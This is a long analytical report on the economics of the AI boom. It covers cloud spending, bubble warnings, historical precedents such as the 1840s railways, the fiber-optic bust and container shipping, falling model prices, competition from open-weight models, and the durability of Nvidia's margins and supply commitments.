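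Zitron also points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't report their AI revenue separately. Microsoft gave an annualized figure of $37 billion in one quarter and no figure in the next. Price increases and compulsory AI features in existing subscriptions also add to reported growth. In *Concentration Risk* (2026), Zitron extends the argument to the whole industry. He thinks its reliance on a few customers or investments could produce a financial crisis in Silicon Valley.

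By a rough estimate, Zitron's "vast majority" is too strong for the cloud market as a whole in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Based on Synergy's data, quarterly spending on cloud infrastructure rose by about $60 billion over that year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI's total costs, excluding stock-based pay, were about $21 billion. Even if all of this was new spending and went to cloud providers, it would explain only about half of the growth. The share could be higher at particular providers, and it's risky for an industry to get even a third of its growth from two unprofitable customers.

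*AI's Affordability Crisis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) argues that AI companies sold their products far below cost and then used the resulting demand to justify huge investments, hoping that users would be too dependent to leave when prices rose. If so, people would buy less at full price than they use today. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but the profit lasted only one quarter.

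Other skeptics accept that the demand is real but doubt that it can grow fast enough. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, by the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), estimates that the large cloud companies need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years to justify their investments. It finds that several independent estimates agree on a 2030 target of $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in additional annual AI revenue, five to six times the current level on generous assumptions. Reaching that target in four years would require growth of roughly 50 to 57% a year.

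A five- or sixfold increase sounds possible in an industry where Anthropic's revenue recently grew 14-fold in a year. But it rests on the doubtful assumption that AI already brings in about half a trillion dollars a year, several times Newton's estimate. Starting from his figures, revenue would have to more than double every year until 2030.

Bernstein and Cummings also compared the developers' losses with those of earlier startups. In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60, more than five times Amazon's rate of loss in 1999. The comparison is out of date for Anthropic, whose operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI was still losing $1.09. Cummings expects someone to make trillions of dollars from AI eventually, but not as soon as the investments require.

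### Official warnings

The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that a "sharp correction" could hit the shares of large technology companies. The BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that the Bank said American share valuations resembled those before the dot-com crash. AI companies' shares then rose further. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered valuations even more stretched.

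The July warning covered borrowing as well as prices. Borrowing to invest in shares had increased significantly since December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Investors who have borrowed may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. Taaffe-Maguire's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the committee was also concerned about AI companies' complex and opaque debts, and uncertain how soon AI would raise productivity.

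The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* had given a similar warning in October 2025, describing valuations as stretched and noting that prices can fall abruptly after technology booms.

Such warnings describe what could go wrong rather than what is likely. The committee's main job is to identify and reduce risks to the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), so it has to consider unlikely dangers too. The warnings are also mostly about share prices, which can fall while a company stays profitable. Even so, unease in the stock market has delayed several medium-sized share offerings, according to The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI’s Price Tag*.

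### British railways in the 1840s

Both sides often cite Britain's railway boom of the 1840s as a precedent. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Railway share prices roughly doubled over the next two years, and in 1846 Parliament authorized some 9,500 miles of new line. Investors usually paid a small deposit for their shares and promised the rest in installments as construction went on. When the companies demanded the money, many shareholders had to sell other investments or borrow.

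Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorized. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at nearly 7% of national income and then fell steeply, so contractors and ironworks lost orders. The network reached about 6,000 miles in 1850, and traffic kept growing, from roughly 70 million passenger journeys that year to more than 300 million in 1870. Passengers, manufacturers and later investors benefited from the network that shareholders had paid for.

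The AI boom is smaller relative to the economy. The five largest American spenders plan to spend $775 billion in 2026, which is about 2.5% of American output, and some of that money goes abroad.

Critics of Cahn's first essay told him that AI chips were like railways, and that the trains would eventually come. In his reply, published by Sequoia Capital, he agreed but thought chip owners were in a worse position than track owners. There is room for only so many lines between two cities, so a railway can often charge high prices. But anyone with enough money can open another AI data center, and customers can send their work to the cheapest one.

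### Fiber-optic networks and Cisco around 2000

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for the internet. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of more than twelvefold a year. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Engineers were also learning to send much more data through each strand. As a result, companies used less than 10% of the new fiber, by common estimates. The industry called the rest "dark fiber" because no light passed through it.

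Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in 2000. Its revenue then fell 30% in one quarter, from $6.7 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next. Cisco also wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold inventory. Internet traffic kept growing throughout. The episode closely matches the example of the cloud company's servers.

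Cisco survived, and by 2005 its annual revenue was higher than before the crash. But its shares lost almost 90% of their value and didn't return to their closing high of March 2000 until December 2025. Investors at the peak had paid more than 100 times the company's annual profit, a price that even a lasting and profitable business could not justify.

The owners of the cables did worse. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, went bankrupt in 2002. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables and owed about $12 billion, also went bankrupt that year, and a Singaporean company bought more than 60% of it for $250 million. Google later bought unused fiber cheaply, and companies such as Netflix could send video to millions of homes over networks whose original investors had lost their money.

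Manav Gupta said on a podcast that Nvidia's data center revenue is approaching 15% of capital spending across the market, about the share that Cisco, Lucent and Nortel together reached in 2000. The three telecom suppliers' sales then collapsed. IBM also reached that level in 1969, but its revenue roughly tripled over the next decade. The ratio shows how much depends on Nvidia's customers, but it doesn't reliably predict what they will do.

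### How AI data centers differ

Unlike the fiber, today's chips are in use. Martin Casado, one of the Andreessen Horowitz investors who wrote the 2023 forecast, says suppliers now sell practically every GPU before making it. Orders for key components run into 2028, as 董 reports, and GPU rental prices have risen again after falling. Casado's firm was launching an AI infrastructure fund, so it had a reason to stress the shortage, but Anthropic's spending on short-term capacity supports his claim.

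A full order book is weaker evidence that demand will last. Cisco had one in 2000, but its customers had ordered more than they needed because they feared shortages, and they canceled orders when conditions changed. Busy chips are evidence only of current demand. If developers pay for the computing with investors' money, use could fall when the investors withdraw.

Today's buyers are stronger than those of 2000. Kash Rangan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, argued in 2024 that established companies with plenty of cash and customers were leading the AI boom, whereas many of those behind the 1990s boom lacked the money and knowledge to succeed. His colleague Eric Sheridan was reassured that cloud companies were investing only a little over 30% of their cloud revenue, similar to earlier cycles. That reassurance no longer holds, because Amazon's latest quarterly capital expenditure, which includes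 warehouses, was 168% of AWS's revenue.

AI chips also lose value faster than track or cable. Cahn expected Nvidia's B100 to perform 2.5 times as well as its predecessor and cost only 25% more. That would halve the price of a given amount of computing, so where chips are plentiful, the owner of an older one would have to cut its rental price by about half to compete. Railway tracks from the 1840s carried trains for decades, and Google could use dark fiber years after the crash. The buyer of a bankrupt AI data center would get a building and a power connection of lasting value, but would have to replace the chips much sooner.

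## The case that the gains pass to model developers or to users

A glut of data centers would hurt their owners but help the companies that rent them. Some people expect model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of AI's profits from the cloud companies and chip makers that supply them. Others think the developers will have to pass most of the gains on to users, because rival models are nearly as good and often much cheaper.

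### Bargaining between developers and suppliers

One argument that developers will keep the gains is that customers care more about the product than about the cloud provider running it. People who subscribe to ChatGPT rarely know which data center answers their questions, so OpenAI can move the work elsewhere without losing them. If a cloud provider dropped a popular model such as Anthropic's Claude, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell, it could lose customers to a rival that still offered it.

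Developers have also found more suppliers. Microsoft had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's models until January 2025, and OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon and others. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs and on custom chips from Google and Amazon. In October 2025 the chip maker AMD, eager to take business from Nvidia, gave OpenAI terms that few customers could get: the right to buy about 10% of AMD for a cent a share. To earn the shares, OpenAI had to buy enough chips and AMD's share price had to rise.

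Both developers are also arranging their own supplies. OpenAI is designing a chip with Broadcom, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with a smaller company, Fluidstack. Such plans can lower a developer's costs even before anything opens. Suppose a cloud provider can supply capacity for $20 that a developer could build and run itself for $24. The provider can't charge much more than $24 for long, because the developer would build instead.

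But building takes time. If the developer needs the capacity next month and would earn $35 by using it, it may agree to pay almost $35. Suppliers can point out that developers have been in this position for most of the boom. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. The group estimates that this spending is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI, and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

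The shortage leads developers to sign long contracts. Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion equal more than 22 years of spending at its latest quarterly rate, or about two and a half years if its spending keeps quadrupling. These contracts protect it against shortages, but it can't move the committed spending to another supplier if computing becomes cheaper.

Anthropic's accounts partly support each side. The share of its revenue that went to suppliers fell until the second quarter of 2026, then rose again when Anthropic had to rent expensive capacity at short notice. Developers would probably keep more of their revenue if chips became plentiful while customers still insisted on particular models. But plentiful chips would lower costs for every developer, and competition could lead them to pass the savings on to customers.

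### Nordhaus's 2% estimate

Economists have long argued that most of the benefit of new technology goes to users. The best-known estimate comes from a 2004 working paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who concluded that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society.

Nordhaus studied what he called Schumpeterian profits, which are the profits a company earns from an innovation above the ordinary return on its capital. He compared productivity with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept most of the value of their ideas, profits should have risen strongly with productivity. The relationship was weak, and he estimated from it that innovators at first kept about 7% of the benefit. He judged that this share then shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up.

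Suppose an innovation is worth $100 to society every year indefinitely. The innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year, and the amount falls by 20% each year after. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today and the total benefit is worth $1,100. The innovator's share is 2.3%, close to his result.

The next year Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that producers kept only a minuscule fraction of the benefit from innovation. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the first paper by its publisher, NBER, suggests that investors may have overvalued internet companies during the dot-com boom because they overestimated how much of the benefit those companies could keep.

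The estimate implies modest profits from AI. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could eventually raise world output by 7%, or about $7 trillion a year, and 2% of that is $140 billion. Nvidia alone made an operating profit equivalent to $310 billion a year in its latest quarter, and most of this exceeds an ordinary return because the company owns few factories. Even the 7% share that innovators keep at first would come to only $490 billion, divided among all AI companies. By Nordhaus's standard, Nvidia is keeping an unusually large share, which competition should reduce.

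But his figure is an average that includes many improvements nobody could own, such as better ways to run a warehouse. Microsoft and Intel surely kept more than 2% of the value of their products. The data also end in 2001, before Google and Facebook became large advertising businesses. A cloud company could also earn a decent profit on its data centers for decades without contradicting the estimate, because it leaves out ordinary returns. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that profits like Nvidia's are normal, but it can't be used to predict how long they will last.

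### Neumann's comparison with container shipping

Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, reached a similar conclusion in *AI Will Not Make You Rich* (Colossus, 2025) by comparing AI with container shipping, which transformed world trade but made very few people rich.

In 1956 Malcom McLean's company launched the first container ship, the *Ideal-X*. Containers could pass between trucks, trains and ships without anyone unpacking them, which saved labor and kept ships from waiting in port. Around 1965 the idea proved itself, and every large shipping line entered the business. Companies spent about $10 billion on container ships between 1967 and 1972, or $80 billion in 2025 money. Capacity outgrew demand for years, so the lines cut their rates. Their profits shrank, and they merged or formed cartels.

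When McLean sold his company in 1969, the shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig got $50 a share for stock he had bought at $8.50 in 1965. Neumann found hardly anyone else who got rich from container shipping itself. Shipbuilders did well until orders collapsed after about 1973. The lasting gains went to companies that used cheap shipping, such as IKEA and Walmart, and to their customers. Older retailers that adapted badly, including Sears and Woolworth, declined.

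The essay explains the difference between containers and personal computers by how much each surprised established companies. IBM and its rivals saw little use for small computers in the 1970s, and *The New York Times* mentioned them only four times in 1976, so startups such as Apple had years to grow before large companies competed with them. Everyone could see the value of containers once they worked, and everyone has noticed AI, so new AI companies get no time to build an advantage without large competitors.

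Neumann expects a few model developers to survive, each funded and owned by one of the largest technology companies. He argues that established companies can dominate an industry without profiting much from it, as the old shipping lines did. He advises investors to look for businesses that can use AI to sell more at lower prices, in fields such as healthcare, education and finance. He warns that if a few large developers cut their spending together, Nvidia and its competitors could not reduce their commitments fast enough.

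OpenAI and Anthropic have so far done better than Neumann predicted. Large technology companies own stakes in both but control neither. The comparison with container shipping is also imperfect, because a container arrives with the same contents whichever shipping line carries it, while a better model can finish work that a worse one can't. Neumann's argument therefore gets stronger as models become more alike.

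### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarized an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter on average, which reduces it to about one-thirteenth of its starting level after a year.

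In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for four hundredths of a cent. Prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for puzzles based on games, and by a factor of 16 to 19 for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study from MIT, put the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test, but prices fell very quickly by either estimate.

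Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Epoch AI found that they fell 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for being first, until competitors catch up. This resembles Nordhaus's account of eroding profits, but the erosion is much faster.

But customers don't necessarily pay 13 times less, because many of them switch to better models. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, collected the prices the two companies charged over the summer. In June, OpenAI introduced its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same price as the previous flagship, $30 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. A month later it cut the price of the smaller Luna from $6 to $1.20. OpenAI's chart indicated that without this cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a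 Chinese model. Competition was pushing down the price of ordinary capability while the price of the best model stayed the same.

These comparisons probably overstate the savings on real work. A company that uses AI to write software also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and those costs fall more slowly than the price of an exam answer. Developers may also have funded some of the price cuts by taking losses, as Nils Lehr argued in a comment on the Roodman and Bye article. This is a serious concern for OpenAI, but less so for Anthropic, which has come close to breaking even.

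### Competition from open-weight models

Much of the pressure on prices comes from *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own or rented computers, usually without paying the developer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which companies sell only as a service. For each open model, it finds when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

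The lag depends on the measurement date. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it in November, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other tests show longer delays. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. By all these estimates, a developer has less than a year to charge a premium for any particular ability before it must offer a better model or give customers another reason to stay.

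Open models are also cheaper to use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on an index of tests and cost 60% as much. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla promotes open software, so he isn't neutral.

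An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, leaving 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two developers would still receive much more than 5% of the spending. If a company sends 100 requests to a model that costs $1 per request, then moves 95 of them to one that costs 2 cents, it spends $1.90 on the cheaper model and $5 on the expensive one. The expensive model's developer still gets 72% of the spending, but the total falls from $100 to $6.90, and the company keeps the difference.

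The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the danger to the leading developers is smaller than it looks. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that their models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of ability. The developers may therefore be able to match an open model's price with a small model of their own. OpenAI did roughly this with Luna, though it had to accept a price 80% lower.

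### What American companies do with Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found in a joint report that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Their investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

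IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese AI models and have paid the developers nothing. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. One of these models summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

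These companies still pay for computers to run the models, and Airbnb uses servers in the United States. Free models therefore take revenue from developers such as OpenAI, but cloud providers and chip makers can still earn money from the computing. Cloud companies might prefer customers to use free models, since customers would have more of their budgets left for computing.

Users may not keep such good terms. According to the House Homeland Security Committee report, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take it six months, so a developer that began charging would have some bargaining power.

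The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. If American companies could prevent this, the open models might fall further behind. The report is mainly about national security. The three companies it covers show that large businesses can run important services on models they got for free, but not how common this is across the economy.

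### When cheaper AI raises total spending

Lower prices can raise the industry's revenue if they lead people to use much more AI. Economists measure this response with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises total spending if elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if elasticity is below 1.

Suppose customers buy 1,000 tasks at $1 each and the price then falls. The table assumes that elasticity stays the same at every price.

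| Elasticity | Tasks at $0.50 | Spending at $0.50 | Spending after a 13-fold price fall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | $707 | $277 |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | $1,414 | $3,606 |

Elasticity is likely to be low where something other than price limits the amount of work. Cheaper AI summaries, for example, would not give Airbnb more support calls to summarize. Elasticity is likely to be high where a lower price makes new uses worthwhile. A software company that could once afford to have AI check only its most important code might have it check all of it, several times a day. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

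Total spending on AI would have risen even at constant prices, because the models improved and many more people learned to use them. Its enormous growth as prices fell therefore doesn't prove that demand is highly elastic. Some businesses are already using lower prices to limit their bills. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* describes a conference where speakers said that open and cheaper models let customers limit their costs while getting as much or more from AI.

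The effect on chip makers also depends on why the price falls. If developers accept lower margins, each task needs as much computing as before, so any additional use raises demand for chips. If better software halves the computing needed for each task, use has to double to keep the same number of chips busy. Users gain in either case. In every row of the table, they save $500 on their original 1,000 tasks when the price halves.

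## Whether Nvidia can keep its margins on AI chips

Nvidia spends about 25 cents to make each dollar's worth of products it sells, a gross margin of about 75%. The margin has stayed high even though Nvidia's largest customers are designing replacements for its chips. It was 65% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, before the AI boom. If it fell back to 65% at today's costs, Nvidia's prices would be 28% lower and it would earn 37% less gross profit on the same number of chips.

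| Fiscal year | Data center revenue ($ billion) | Total revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 56.9% |
| 2024 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 72.7% |
| 2025 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 75.0% |
| 2026 | 193.7 | 215.9 | 71.1% |
| 2027, first nine months | 271.9 | 293.7 | 74.9% |

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter, which ended in October 2026. Data center sales that quarter were $107.6 billion, seven times as much as in all of fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared. The margin was low in fiscal 2023 mostly because Nvidia wrote off unsold stock. It dipped in fiscal 2026 because of new export rules and the early costs of Blackwell, then a new generation of chips.

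### CUDA and the cost of switching

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Nvidia and outside programmers have since written a huge collection of ready-made routines for it, for tasks such as multiplying tables of numbers and passing data between chips. A company that switches to another supplier's chips may have to rewrite the most heavily used routines to get full speed. It also has to check that its models still give the right results, and its engineers have to learn to diagnose new kinds of failure.

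Most of these costs don't depend on how many chips the customer buys, so CUDA protects Nvidia much better against losing small customers than large ones. If switching cost $200 million in engineering work and cut the cost of computing by 20%, a company that spends $50 million a year on computing would need 20 years to recover the expense, while a developer that spends $10 billion a year would need about five weeks.

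Switching from Nvidia's chips is possible, since Anthropic runs Claude on three companies' chips. Researchers write most models in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which work with several makers' chips, and AI coding tools should make the remaining conversion work cheaper. Nvidia's CUDA software is still valuable to a cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers, because most of them already have software that works on Nvidia's chips.

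### Networking

Developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after every step. Suppose the chips calculate for 8 milliseconds and then wait 4 milliseconds for data. A faster network that cuts the wait to 2 milliseconds lets the same chips do 20% more work.

Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox for about $7 billion in 2020, and now sells whole racks in which 72 GPUs work almost as a single GPU. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, networking equipment brought in $8.2 billion, about 16% of data center revenue. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that the output of a large installation increasingly depends on its network, memory, power supply and cooling, as well as on the processor.

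Networking gives Nvidia less protection against Google, which can link 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs in a single system. Nvidia has also begun to let other companies connect their own chips to its racks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a reprint of the company's results announcement, describes one such arrangement with the chip designer MediaTek. This lets Nvidia earn something from a customer that prefers a custom chip, though much less than if it sold the processor too.

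### A new generation every year

A custom chip takes two or three years to design. Once it is ready, it has to compete with Nvidia's latest products, and Nvidia now releases a new one every year. Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on the market (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia plans to follow it with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

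The industry analyst Zeus Kerravala reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into use in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell systems took. He argues that Nvidia's real protection is the systems, software and supply chain around the chip. Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, after the disclosure of personal behavior that the board said was inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, is filling in. Nvidia's roadmap to 2028 was in place before Huang left, so his departure may not visibly affect its products for several years.

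The yearly schedule also creates risks for Nvidia. A late or faulty generation would give competitors a chance to take sales, and customers who expect a much better chip next year have a reason to delay purchases whenever computing isn't scarce.

### Early claims on packaging and memory

An AI processor needs *high-bandwidth memory*, memory chips stacked so that data reaches the processor quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. TSMC then mounts the processor beside the memory on a thin slice of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Both memory and packaging have been in short supply. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would use about 60% of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2026.

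Nvidia reserves supplies years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mostly because of memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, which cites the company's filing. A competitor with an equally good chip would still have to find memory and packaging, and few competitors sell enough to justify orders this large.

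### Why a more expensive chip can cost less to use

Buyers care about the cost of the work a chip does, and the chip's price is only part of that cost. In a hypothetical example, two chips use the same amount of power and each lasts five years.

| Cost over five years | Nvidia chip | Competing chip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chip | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Share of server, network and building | $20,000 | $20,000 |
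| Electricity and upkeep | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$70,000** | **$55,000** |
| Units of work completed | 100 | 70 |
| **Cost per unit** | **$700** | **$786** |

The Nvidia chip costs 60% more to buy than the competing chip, but each unit of work costs 11% less. The competitor would have to cut its chip's price to $19,000 to match Nvidia's cost per unit. If better software let the competing chip complete 80 units, each would cost $688, and Nvidia would lose its advantage.

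A shortage of electricity makes the better chip even more valuable. Buyers who can install as many chips as they like would pay up to about $48,600 for an Nvidia chip, above which the competing chip is cheaper per unit of work. If a data center has power for only 1,000 chips and can sell each unit of work for $1,000, it earns $30,000 on each Nvidia chip but only $15,000 on each competing chip, so its owner would pay up to $55,000 for the Nvidia chip. Nvidia's pricing power therefore comes partly from the difficulty of connecting new data centers to the grid, and it will weaken if electricity becomes easier to get.

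### The buyers

Nvidia's data center sales to the largest cloud and internet companies rose 71% in a year, to $60.1 billion. Sales to all other customers nearly tripled, to $47.5 billion, and accounted for more than half of the total growth.

In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026), the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that this second group is Nvidia's best defense against custom chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all design their own chips, while neoclouds such as CoreWeave do not. But many neoclouds need Nvidia's financial support to grow, and Kress has said the company will be selective in giving it. The smaller buyers' share of data center revenue slipped from 45.3% to 44.1% in the latest quarter, which is too small a change to show a trend.

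The two groups are also connected. In its commentary for the previous quarter, Nvidia attributed part of the smaller buyers' growth to the largest cloud companies, which rent capacity from neoclouds. If Microsoft needed less computing, some neoclouds would need fewer chips.

### Why Nvidia expects a lower margin

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027, and it expects its gross margin to fall to 71 to 72%. It had warned of the decline in August. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* attributes the decline to a sharp rise in memory prices.

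At the middle of that range, Nvidia's cost of production would rise 27% from one quarter to the next, while its revenue would rise 12%. Operating profit would still increase from $77.5 billion to about $82 billion, but that is about $4 billion less than it would be with an unchanged margin. The quarter also has an extra week, so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%. But Nvidia's forecasts have tended to be cautious. It predicted revenue of $108 billion and a 74% margin for the latest quarter and exceeded both.

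Nvidia expects the margin to recover to between 72 and 73% in fiscal 2028 "as pricing adjusts", according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. If its costs stayed at the January level, it could reach the middle of that range by raising prices about 4%, while returning to 74.8% would take an increase of about 13%. The lower target suggests that Nvidia either can't pass on the whole cost increase or prefers not to give customers another reason to seek alternatives.

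Memory makers have gained some bargaining power, but Nvidia's costs are low relative to its prices, which limits how much suppliers can reduce its profits. If all its suppliers raised their prices by 20% and Nvidia didn't raise its own, its gross margin would fall from 74.8% to 69.8% and its gross profit by 7%. Suppliers would have to double their prices to reduce the margin to 50%. If competition instead forced Nvidia to cut its own prices by 20%, its gross profit would fall by 27%.

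TSMC could probably charge Nvidia more than it does, because no other foundry could quickly make Nvidia's most advanced chips in the same quantities. TSMC's latest quarterly revenue from all its customers was only a little more than half of Nvidia's gross profit. But TSMC wants Nvidia's orders to continue after the shortage, which gives it a reason to keep prices lower. Nvidia's margin therefore depends partly on TSMC continuing to charge less than it could.

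### What the commitments would mean if demand fell

Supply contracts protect Nvidia in a shortage, but in a downturn it would have to pay for parts it couldn't use. If the $390 billion falls due evenly over three years, Nvidia would pay $130 billion a year. That is enough for annual sales of $473 billion if supplies cost 27.5% of revenue, in line with the margin Nvidia expects next year. The table shows what would happen at lower sales, assuming the surplus parts were worthless and Nvidia's prices stayed the same.

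| Annual sales ($ billion) | Supplies needed ($ billion) | Surplus ($ billion) | Gross margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 473 | 130 | 0 | 72.5% |
| 400 | 110 | 20 | 67.5% |
| 300 | 82.5 | 47.5 | 56.7% |
| 200 | 55 | 75 | 35.0% |

Nvidia is on course for revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 and has forecast growth of roughly 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring revenue to about $740 billion. By a rough calculation, sales could fall more than a third short of that forecast before Nvidia had ordered too much. That leaves ample room for growth to slow, but not for sales to fall well below their present level, as Cisco's did in 2001.

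The table is too pessimistic in that Nvidia could delay some deliveries or use the memory in later products. But a fall in demand large enough to leave Nvidia with surplus parts would probably force it to cut prices as well, which makes the table too optimistic. Of the commitments Nvidia had in July, $92 billion was due by January 2027, about as much in each of the following two fiscal years, and only $12 billion later. Shilov puts its total commitments at $540 billion when promises to customers are included, and a downturn could make those promises more expensive at the same time as it left Nvidia with surplus parts.

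Twice since 2022, Nvidia's gross margin has fallen sharply after it lost sales in part of its market. When demand for gaming chips fell in 2022, it took charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for unsold stock, and its margin dropped from 65.5% to 43.5% in one quarter. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, and its margin for the quarter was 61.0%, compared with the 71.3% it reported excluding that charge. Both times the margin recovered within a year because other customers were soon buying everything Nvidia could make, which they could not have done in a general downturn.

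### Custom chips from Google and Amazon

A chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000 costs roughly $10,000 to make. A cloud company that designs its own chip can avoid paying most of the difference. In the earlier example, a custom chip that did 70% as much work as Nvidia's would be worth using if the cloud company could get it for less than $19,000.

Only companies that need many chips can afford to design their own. A design that costs $1 billion adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000 of them, but only $1,000 if it makes a million. The threat to Nvidia therefore comes mainly from its largest customers.

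Google has used its own AI chips, called TPUs, in its data centers since 2015. For years, other companies could only rent them through Google's cloud service. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and in December Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of racks containing them. Once outside customers can buy TPU racks, Google's chips compete with Nvidia's for those customers' spending as well as Google's own.

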